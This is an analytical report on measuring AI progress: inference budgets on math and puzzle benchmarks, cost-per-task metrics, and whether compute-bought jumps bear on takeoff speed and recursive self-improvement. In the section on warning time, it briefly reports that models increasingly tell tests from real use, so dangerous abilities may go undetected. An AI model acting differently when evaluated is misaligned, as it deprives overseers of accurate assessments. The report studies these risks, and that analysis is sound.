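A benchmark can make inference spending visible by setting the budget before the test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Willison quotes Astra's list price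 as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, $300 buys at most 6 million output tokens, and fewer in practice because the budget also covers the text the model reads.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
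|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none could have counted under the original rules. Luck also contributed to the total of five. If these success rates held for a single attempt with a budget of about $1,400, Astra would solve about 3.2 of the 68 problems on average.

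The cheapest solutions to the five solved problems cost less than $1,600 in total, but all the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The extra $200,000 bought three more solutions, or about $67,000 each. Much of it was spent on problems that Astra never solved, because nobody knew beforehand which ones it could solve.

AI companies often leave those failures out of their announcements. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI acknowledged failing on other major problems but did not disclose how many or what the attempts cost. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. The count in the raw series rises from 2 to 17 in two months. Epoch AI can't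 add the outside solutions to its fixed-budget score because they didn't follow its protocol.

The benchmark's budget must also cover writing the proof in a form that Lean accepts, in addition to discovering it. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal version.

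### One model under two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two harnesses. The Standard harness works with any company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

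| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

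The 99.9 per cent result cost about $7,000 less than the 62.7 per cent result and used the same model, so neither greater spending nor training compute can explain the difference. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Adjusting for compute therefore makes the tools' contribution look larger.

Part of the saving in total cost, however, could come from solving more games, because a model that fails to understand a game may keep playing and spending. ARC Prize also compared the harnesses on 167 combinations of game and effort level that both solved, across its public and private games, and the Provider Adapter still used 49 per cent fewer tokens. Without it, the model probably had to work out again what it had already learned.

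The table also shows that a higher effort setting doesn't always cost more. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored highest and cost least at maximum effort. An analyst who used the effort setting as a measure of inference compute would have got the direction of the change wrong.

Tools also confuse comparisons between models. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different tests. Astra's 62.7 per cent is the fairer comparison with Sol's score, and it is still far higher.

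### FLOP, tokens, prices and completed tasks

FLOP is the best unit for comparing reasoning compute with training compute, but outsiders can rarely calculate it for closed models. Tokens are easy to count and work well for comparing reasoning lengths within one model. They are less useful for comparing models, because a token from a large network takes more operations than one from a small network. Dollar prices can be used to compare any models on the market, but they also reflect hardware costs and profit margins.

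A price per token can fall while the price of getting something done rises. The two are related by

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, while a new one costs $5 per million but reasons for 40,000 tokens. If both always succeed, the cost per task rises tenfold, from 2 cents to 20, even though the price per token halves. But if the old model succeeds only once in twenty attempts and checking its answers is free, it costs an average of 40 cents per success, twice as much as the new model.

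Price studies also differ in what they hold constant. Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the longer reasoning of newer models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses posted prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026 and combines many benchmarks into one capability scale.

| Study | What is priced | What stays fixed | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
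| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark | Score | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark with the record-holding model | Nothing | 3 to 18 times dearer |
| Zhu | A token | The model | 7% cheaper |
| Zhu | A token | Capability | 40% cheaper |
| Zhu | A completed task | Capability | Unclear |

The first two rows show opposite trends because matching an old level of performance gets cheaper, while setting a new record takes much more inference. Both can be true of the same models. If token prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

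Zhu's two token prices differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead, so following each model separately misses most of the improvement. The 40 per cent figure also depends on how the capability scale is built. Removing six benchmarks that models may have seen in training left the ranking of the models almost unchanged but altered the distances between them. The yearly fall ranged from 29 to 59 per cent, depending on whether the scale included those benchmarks and how Zhu corrected for measurement error.

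Zhu couldn't tell whether completed tasks became cheaper at a given capability. Three versions of the calculation gave different directions of change, and all were consistent with no change. The number of tokens each model used per task came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so the data could not show whether models became more or less wordy over time. Zhu withdrew the per-task result of an earlier version of the paper. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the cost of reaching a given performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on that study's frontier of cheapest models, so they can't contradict its finding.

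None of these price changes reflects better methods alone. To better isolate the effect of methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies compete to offer, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes this as close to estimates of progress in pre-training. But the threefold figure covers only models that were the cheapest or best at their level. For all open models on GPQA Diamond, the hardware-adjusted estimate showed no fall in cost, though with a wide margin of error.

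When a reasoning model sets a record, the most informative adjustment is usually cost per completed task at a single date's prices, as long as it includes the cost of failed attempts. Using prices from different years would count cheaper chips and thinner margins as better reasoning. Cost per task is still only an average, and *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* raises the possibility of a threshold, where a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that no number of $100 queries could. Dividing performance by cost would then hide what the larger budget made possible.

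## Whether a jump bought with compute counts as evidence about takeoff

Compute explains nearly all of some jumps, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and less than a quarter of others, such as the gain from GPT-4 to o3. People who expect AI to develop gradually can use the first kind of result to argue that past jumps tell us little about takeoff. The argument runs as follows:

1. People cite past jumps in AI as signs that a new idea can suddenly produce great ability.
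2. Developers bought most of each jump with extra compute.
3. Compute grows gradually, visibly and at great cost.
4. Past jumps therefore give little support to an abrupt takeoff.

Premise 1 doesn't fit the best-known use of AlphaGo. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo added very little innovation to the AI technology it built on, yet broke the trend in Go. He was attacking the assumption that a system with 95 per cent of a later system's technology must have at least a tenth of its impact. Showing that AlphaGo's new ideas were modest and its cluster large doesn't answer him, because he already thinks a modest change can be enough to break a trend. A gradualist has to show that the cluster could not have come suddenly, which is premise 3.

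A wiki page, *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, raises the question of whether Go ability also jumped inside DeepMind. If the engineers saw it improve steadily over many prototypes, part of the public jump came from when the company chose to publish.

### Confounder or means

Premise 2 is false as a general claim. It holds for GPT-3 and roughly for OpenAI Five, but GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and AlphaGo Zero kept most of its lead after a correction for inference hardware. The premise's account of the jumps that did use far more compute also has a problem.

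Suppose a school introduces a new reading course and its pupils' scores rise. If classes also became smaller that year for unrelated reasons, class size is a confounder, a separate cause that changed at the same time, and an analyst should subtract its effect. But if the course works by getting pupils to read more at home, comparing only pupils who read equally often at home would remove much of the course's own effect.

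If chips get cheaper and every developer buys more of them, the extra compute is a confounder when measuring the effect of a new method. But if a developer buys more chips because the new method can turn them into performance, the extra compute is part of the method's effect.

In the hypothetical game from the start of this report, the new program finished 1,000 points above the trend, and 600 of those points came from compute beyond the expected growth. If the developer would have bought the same machine without the invention, the invention caused 400 points of the jump. It caused all 1,000 if nobody would have bought the machine otherwise. In an intermediate case, the developer would have been willing to spend 25 times the expected amount on the old method. That method would have gained 350 points from the extra compute, so the invention would account for the remaining 650.

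In Go, most of the extra compute looks like a means of applying new ideas. Older programs had not reached professional level even on large clusters, and they had no good use for AlphaGo's weeks of training. However, Google's willingness to pay for a Go project was a separate cause of the jump, and a small team with the same ideas would not have had that funding.

Language models are a mixed case. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small experiments, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 35 per cent of the Transformer's loss above its floor but only 27 per cent of the LSTM's. Part of what GPT-3 gained from more compute therefore depended on the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017. OpenAI Five fits the deflationary account better, since its developers mainly ran an existing algorithm at much larger scale.

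In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the writer Gwern made the related objection that a trend continues only if someone finds a new method when the old one stops producing improvements. Progress with pure tree search in Go had stagnated before AlphaGo, and in 2021 programs that relied on it still played far below human champions. Saying that AlphaGo merely continued a trend therefore leaves out the invention that kept the trend going. Astral Codex Ten accepts this but replies that progress can depend on inventions and still be gradual.

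Brundage also thought that the large role of hardware was important news about AI. He had argued that people should be somewhat less impressed by AlphaGo's methods, but he took the result as a sign that deep reinforcement learning would keep improving with more hardware and data. In Atari video games, he found that AI had been roughly level with humans only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, its average score across games was about six times the human level. If a method scales well, extra compute can quickly take it from below human level to well above it.

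Even so, an idea that improves performance through greater use of compute may do so gradually. Three years passed between the Transformer and GPT-3. How abrupt such a jump can be depends on how quickly a developer can assemble the compute.

### Multiplying a budget in one step

Premise 3 fairly describes the world's total stock of chips, but a single project's compute can grow much faster. If the best earlier system used a thousandth of the compute a sponsor could redirect, the next system can use a thousand times as much. In the Go regression, each tenfold increase in compute adds 246 Elo points, so a thousandfold increase would add about 740, or nearly four years of progress at Christiano's rate of 200 points a year. If the earlier system already used a quarter of the available compute, the next can use only four times as much, which would add about 150 points.

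With a compute overhang, a developer doesn't need to buy new hardware. Hippke's tests showed that an ordinary processor from 1994 could have played chess at Kasparov's level running Stockfish 8. If a programmer had written that software in 1994, owners of home computers could have used it the same day, and the gradual growth of hardware would not have limited how fast chess programs improved that year.

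Redirecting machines also makes growth in compute less visible. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, in figures published in November 2026, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. On their own, these figures don't separate the effect of reassigning machines from that of running agents more efficiently, but they do show that one use of compute can grow much faster than the total. Outsiders can watch companies build data centres but can't tell how much of the compute goes into each closed model.

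Brundage proposed a thought experiment in which DeepMind attempted AlphaGo 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms. Better hardware alone might then have taken it from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. If DeepMind had tried 10 or 20 years earlier than it did, those algorithms would probably not have been enough. The project may have made sense only around 2015, when the hardware was ready.

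The Go figures allow a rough check. If compute doubles every year, a ten-year delay would give AlphaGo about 1,000 times as much. At 246 points per tenfold increase, its rating would rise from 3,140 to about 3,880, above that of the version that beat Lee Sedol. But Crazy Stone could also use ten years of better hardware. It would reach about 2,930 at Coulom's 100 points per doubling, or about 2,530 at the 60 points per doubling that MoGo gained in its largest measured searches. AlphaGo's lead would then be between 950 and 1,350 points, compared with its actual lead of 1,211.

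A delay would therefore not have made the jump much larger in Elo, unless the older programs had stayed on small machines or stopped benefiting from bigger ones. But the jump would have ended at a higher level. AlphaGo went from the level of strong amateurs to that of a professional, whereas the delayed version might have passed the best professionals in its first public match.

The thought experiment also assumes that nobody else would have combined neural networks with tree search in the meantime. That is unlikely, because Facebook and the developers of Zen were already using neural networks when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

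### Neglected fields and heavily funded ones

Christiano's main reply is that leaps like AlphaGo's happen where few people have been trying. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said Go had so much room for progress because there had been "extremely little investment" in it. Even AlphaGo's prototype took far more engineering than any previous Go program. He expects most new technologies to start small and weak, then to progress more steadily as they become important and attract money and staff. He thought deep learning had already reached this stage, with each new idea worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

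The two men spent much of their debate on a future in which investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano expects far fewer jumps like AlphaGo in that world, because anyone who could get a large gain from existing machines would probably already have done so. The biggest projects would also have little room left to multiply their budgets.

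Gradualists can also point out that a developer planning to use 10,000 times as much compute as before would normally try a hundredfold increase first. The trial costs only 1 per cent as much as the full run, so skipping it would be reckless. The trial would show the developer part of the gain in advance.

The trial run is a limited safeguard. Outsiders learn nothing if the company keeps the result secret, and the full run could follow within months. The smaller run may also show no sign of an ability that the larger one will have. GPT-3 showed no sign of the ability measured by the Word in Context test, but PaLM, trained with only about eight times as much compute, did. A trial with a hundredth of the final compute could miss such an ability.

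Yudkowsky answered that the decisive step need not come from a mature industry. In his exchange with Christiano, he agreed that a slightly worse AI would exist before an extremely powerful one, but the slightly worse system might not be the one whose results lead a company's board to invest $100 million in scaling it up. If a new result causes the spending on compute, adjusting for compute would remove the most important part of what happened. He also pointed out that no earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas had reached a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency had preceded Bitcoin by a year with a tenth of its transactions.

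Those examples support him less than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten describes cryptocurrency as still small and hard to use in 2010 and as a major business only by 2020. Bitcoin had no close predecessor, but competitors and governments had years to respond before it became large. The $100 million figure is also dated. Epoch AI puts the training cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million, so a hundredfold increase over that would cost $50 billion unless computing became cheaper. But spending $100 million could still be a huge increase for an approach that has so far received only a few hundred thousand dollars.

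Yudkowsky also doubts that investors would fill the gaps as reliably as Christiano expects. He noted that stock markets, which have many more participants than the semiconductor or car industries, had been slow to react to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande. This is a fair objection to the claim that investors always act early, but Christiano needs only the weaker claim that more investment makes large unexploited gains rarer.

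The atomic bomb is the hardest historical case for Christiano, and he called it the outer limit of what he finds plausible. A single government project suddenly produced a weapon far more destructive than any before it. He replied that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 per cent of world spending on munitions. The project used only a couple of per cent of that total. The bomb therefore shows that a small part of a heavily funded effort can produce a leap in one measure of performance, although its early advantage in destruction per dollar was much smaller.

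Reasoning models provide a more recent test. Language models were already heavily funded by 2024, yet o1 and its successors brought a one-off jump on several measures of capability. They needed little extra training compute, and companies could produce the longer answers on machines they already had. This compute overhang in a well-funded industry is evidence against Christiano's view, but the jump's relatively small size supports it. Ho and Berg's central estimate is that the jump was worth ten times as much pre-training compute, or half a GPT generation on a logarithmic scale. AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone was much larger, equivalent to an 80,000-fold increase in compute at the Go regression's slope.

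### What faster growth in compute implies

If compute explains most of AI's progress, we also have to ask how long compute can keep growing. In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest machine learning experiments. According to Carey's summary in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), its main finding was that compute had increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do, might plausibly arrive soon.

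Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If the compute behind AI's observed progress had grown faster than people thought, they had been overestimating how much each increase in compute achieved.

Suppose a record rises 200 points a year entirely because of added compute. An observer who believes that compute doubles every year will conclude that a tenfold increase adds about 660 points. If compute is actually doubling every 3.5 months, it grows nearly elevenfold a year, and a tenfold increase adds only about 190 points. If compute growth later slows to one doubling a year, progress would fall from 200 points a year to fewer than 60. The drop would be smaller if better methods had produced some of the original 200 points.

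Garfinkel also concluded that such fast growth was less sustainable than people had assumed, and cited Carey's argument that it would run into physical and financial limits within the decade. If a given amount of computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, sustaining elevenfold annual growth means raising spending about sixfold a year. At that rate, a $10 million experiment would become an $80 billion one after five years. Garfinkel noted that researchers in other fields nearly always treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research budgets have grown exponentially while they still develop new drugs at about the same rate.

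The growth slowed even sooner. Doubling every 3.5 months would have increased training compute more than 400-fold between AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 and GPT-3's in May 2020. By the rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero given earlier, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much. Carey's point about limits to spending therefore looks right. Garfinkel's expectation of disappointing progress looks less accurate, since GPT-3 impressed many people despite the slowdown. But Go and language are different problems, so the comparison doesn't measure the returns to compute in either.

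A slowdown could also make a later jump possible. If developers reach their spending limit and existing methods stop improving, a much better method could immediately use the large clusters they have already built. Someone who accepts Garfinkel's argument might therefore expect slower progress for a while and still worry about compute overhang. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological progress once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if compute stops growing.

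The main reply to Garfinkel is that the absolute amount of compute may matter more than recent returns. Garfinkel set out what this reply would have to establish:

- an estimate, made without using recent returns to compute, of the minimum needed for a system with the abilities of the human brain;
- a forecast that developers will reach that amount before growth in compute slows;
- a reason to think that having enough compute would be nearly sufficient for training such a system quickly.

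If all of this held, OpenAI's data would mean the threshold is closer, perhaps five years away instead of ten. Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all three parts convincing.

The third part now looks weaker. *Concerns with BioAnchors Timelines* cites an estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and notes that a $10,000 graphics processor could perform 10¹⁴. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP, as much as a computer with the brain's processing power, taken as 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform in four years. On one version of the threshold argument, there was a 22 per cent chance that this much compute was enough to train an AI that would transform the world, but nobody produced one. Training PaLM later took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 80 years of the same computer's work, and PaLM did not transform the world either. These cases count against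 low thresholds and against the idea that compute alone is enough, but a higher threshold remains possible.

If there is such a threshold, premises 2 and 3 could both be true and the conclusion still false, because compute could grow gradually while ability changed suddenly once compute passed the critical amount. Yudkowsky compares this with a nuclear reactor, where a small increase in the number of neutrons each reaction produces can turn a dying chain reaction into a growing one. He also cites human evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

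Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could produce a large gain that had gone unused. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would take such gains as soon as they found them. This is a good reason to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight, but it doesn't rule out a threshold.

### Where the argument holds

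The deflationary argument works best for a heavily funded field that is scaling up a known method. The closest example is language models between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Compute explains much of their improvement, and by the end of that period developers had to build very large clusters to go further. Even in this case, a single step could be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because a company only had to decide to pay for it.

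Premise 3 fails in a neglected field. A rich sponsor can multiply the compute at once, as DeepMind did in Go, and adjusting for compute then removes much of what made the jump sudden. But since such fields attract little money, a leap in one usually has little immediate effect on the world. It would bear on takeoff mainly if a neglected method were general enough to overtake the heavily funded ones before their developers could copy it. Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree about that possibility, and the history of compute-adjusted records can't settle it. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

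Premise 3 also fails in a heavily funded field if a new method can use the machines already in place. Reasoning models are the clearest example, and their jump was moderate. We can't tell from one case how large the next jump might be, and the potential gain grows with the number of machines installed.

Where the argument holds, it rules out less than people may assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which compute is central and progress is continuous throughout. The model still predicts that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

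## Which performance series answers which takeoff question

People ask different questions about takeoff. A government may want to know how much warning it will get, while a company may ask whether one rival could pull far ahead. Others worry about how fast a dangerous ability will spread, or whether AI could speed up AI research without more chips. Each question needs its own performance series, because the effect of compute should be removed for some questions and is the main concern in others.

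### How much warning outsiders will get

The raw series is the right record for a government preparing for AI-run cyberattacks. The government needs to know when a system will be able to carry them out, and it makes no difference to the victims whether better methods or a larger cluster produced the ability. In the invented game, 600 of the 1,000 unexpected points came from unusual amounts of compute, but anyone who had prepared only for the trend would have been unready for all 1,000. Compute data can still help with forecasting, since a data centre under construction is an early sign that a larger model may follow.

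The best-known raw series for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score using the method from Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone paper. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

A public index can overstate the warning time, because developers have stronger models than the ones they release. Suppose a dangerous ability lies 14 points above the best public model. At the recent rate of progress, outsiders would expect a year's warning. If a developer already has an unreleased model 7 points above the best public one, outsiders have only six months.

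Unreleased models affected judgments of AI progress in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that reading is untenable once the unreleased models are included.

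Tests can also miss an ability. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also note that governments may adopt ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Secrecy and weak tests make waiting riskier because they shorten the raw performance series.

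### Whether one developer can pull far ahead

To judge a developer's possible lead, one should compare what each company could achieve with the largest budget available to it. Comparing them at equal compute removes the compute advantage the leader would really have. Released models show only what each company chose to spend and publish.

Suppose one developer can use ten times as much training compute as its nearest rival and has methods a year ahead. On Ho and colleagues' average slope, the extra compute equals about eight and a half months of progress at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses a steeper slope, on which the extra compute equals about 13 months. The better methods add about six and a half months on Ho and colleagues' figures and about six on Cunningham and colleagues'. The total lead is therefore 15 to 19 months,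 and it would be larger if the new methods worked especially well at large scale.

The two parts of that lead would last for different lengths of time, because rivals might copy the methods or hire people who know them, but they would have to buy or rent the chips.

Developers use compute to run models as well as to train them. A developer with more chips can run more copies of its model, which a score for one copy doesn't measure. Developers can also shift chips to running models quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

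Faster progress also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A company six months ahead leads by 7 ECI points when progress runs at 14 points a year, but by 14 points if the rate doubles. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power.

### How fast an ability spreads

An ability spreads as more people can afford it, so the relevant series is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Dollars are a better unit than FLOP here, because cheaper chips help an ability spread just as better methods do.

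Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate applied to an ability that first cost $1 billion to train, the cost would fall to $1 million in about seven and a half years, or about four and a half if computing also became ten times cheaper every four years. These are only illustrations, since the cost of matching GPT-2 may fall at a different rate from the cost of matching a frontier model.

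Many users don't need to train a model, because the developer sells access or publishes the model's parameters. For them, the price per completed task matters more. Affordability sets only an upper limit on how far an ability spreads. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly, including more than half the population in some countries, but that adoption is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

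### Effective compute and Davidson's framework

Takeoff forecasts often combine hardware and methods into a single measure called effective compute. A developer with ten times as many chips and three times the efficiency in its methods has 30 times the effective compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term differently, to mean the amount of research work that AI systems can supply rather than the compute behind a trained model.

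Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the source of the three-year takeoff estimate in the previous section, relies on effective compute. In Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, AI capabilities rise with training compute and with work on better algorithms. The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute is needed to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs to AI that can do all of them, and on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. That improvement can speed up as AI takes over some of the work. Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI being able to do all human jobs, according to Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers replace his inputs with their own.

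Effective compute is still an input, so its effect on capability has to be estimated. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses at this effect for AI systems that already match top human researchers. Each tenfold increase would allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, and raise their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on several exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. AlphaGo Zero suggests a higher figure of two to four standard deviations. The post describes itself as speculative, which fits the spread between these figures.

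### The time needed to cross a gap

The following calculation shows why the source of effective compute matters. All of its inputs are assumptions:

- The gap to be crossed is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000 in effective compute.
- Physical compute grows fivefold a year.
- Better algorithms add a threefold gain a year.

Hardware and algorithms together raise effective compute 15-fold a year, the same rate Redwood Research uses. That is 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes about 3.4 years.

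| Assumed conditions | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms both improve as above | 1.18 | 3.4 |
| Hardware fixed, algorithms improve as above | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| Hardware fixed, algorithmic progress five times faster | 2.39 | 1.7 |
| Hardware fixed, algorithmic progress five times faster, but half the original gain needed growing compute | 1.19 | 3.4 |

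"Five times faster" means that AI researchers make five years of algorithmic progress in one. Each year's progress is a threefold gain, so five years' worth multiplies to a 243-fold gain, which makes this case very fast even without new chips.

The last row covers the possibility that some algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale. If half the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, depended on growing compute, algorithms alone would have supplied a 1.7-fold gain a year instead of threefold. Making that progress five times faster brings the crossing time back to 3.4 years. Without new hardware, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times faster to match the ordinary combined rate if none of the gain depends on growing compute, and 4.9 times faster if half does.

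Halving the gain may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do, and this might recover some of the lost gain.

The table also assumes constant rates, but a feedback loop would change them. Redwood Research's median guess is a gain of about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At that pace, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight months. Whether research could go that fast without new chips depends largely on experiments.

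### Research without more chips

Testing whether AI can speed up AI research without more chips requires measuring progress at fixed compute, including the compute used for experiments. Most compute adjustments count only the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A developer could keep its final runs the same size but find better methods by running ten times as many experiments. A series adjusted for training compute would show this as pure progress in methods, even though it required many more chips.

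Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the problem with this equation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it improves. F is research effort, which combines research compute K with human or AI labour L. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, λ allows for the inefficiency of many researchers working in parallel, and θ is a constant.

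Whether growth can be explosive on fixed hardware depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, a developer can make up for scarce compute with more thinking, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Explosive growth then requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, adding labour eventually achieves little because testing ideas still takes compute, and explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find this implausible, since even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

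They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research compute directly, σ was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

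The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the second regression can measure little more than how staff numbers changed with prices, holding training compute constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

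Davidson, who wrote a 2025 post on the dispute, thinks compute is unlikely to stall the loop in its early stages. He argues that very large numbers of capable AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones, running them at smaller scale and stopping failures early. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives this some support. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that developers could have made about half of them even if limited to eight H100 chips. But the count doesn't measure how much each innovation contributed, and the half that needed more compute may have produced most of the gain. Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant compute, the amount required doubled each year.

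A bottleneck can rule out explosive growth and still allow a large speed-up. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, if compute and labour start with equal weight and there is no penalty for working in parallel, unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort when the elasticity, σ, is 0.5, but can raise it 16-fold when σ is 0.8. The fivefold speed-up in the crossing-time table would require σ to be at least about 0.7. The dispute is therefore partly about how far σ is below 1, and existing estimates are far too imprecise to settle that.

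*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It is more confident about diminishing returns, citing estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three fields of AI research. These estimates put progress relative to the growth of research effort between 1.2 and 1.9, and a fully automated loop would accelerate at any value above 1. But if half the measured progress had depended on growing compute, the range would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, and the loop would slow down.

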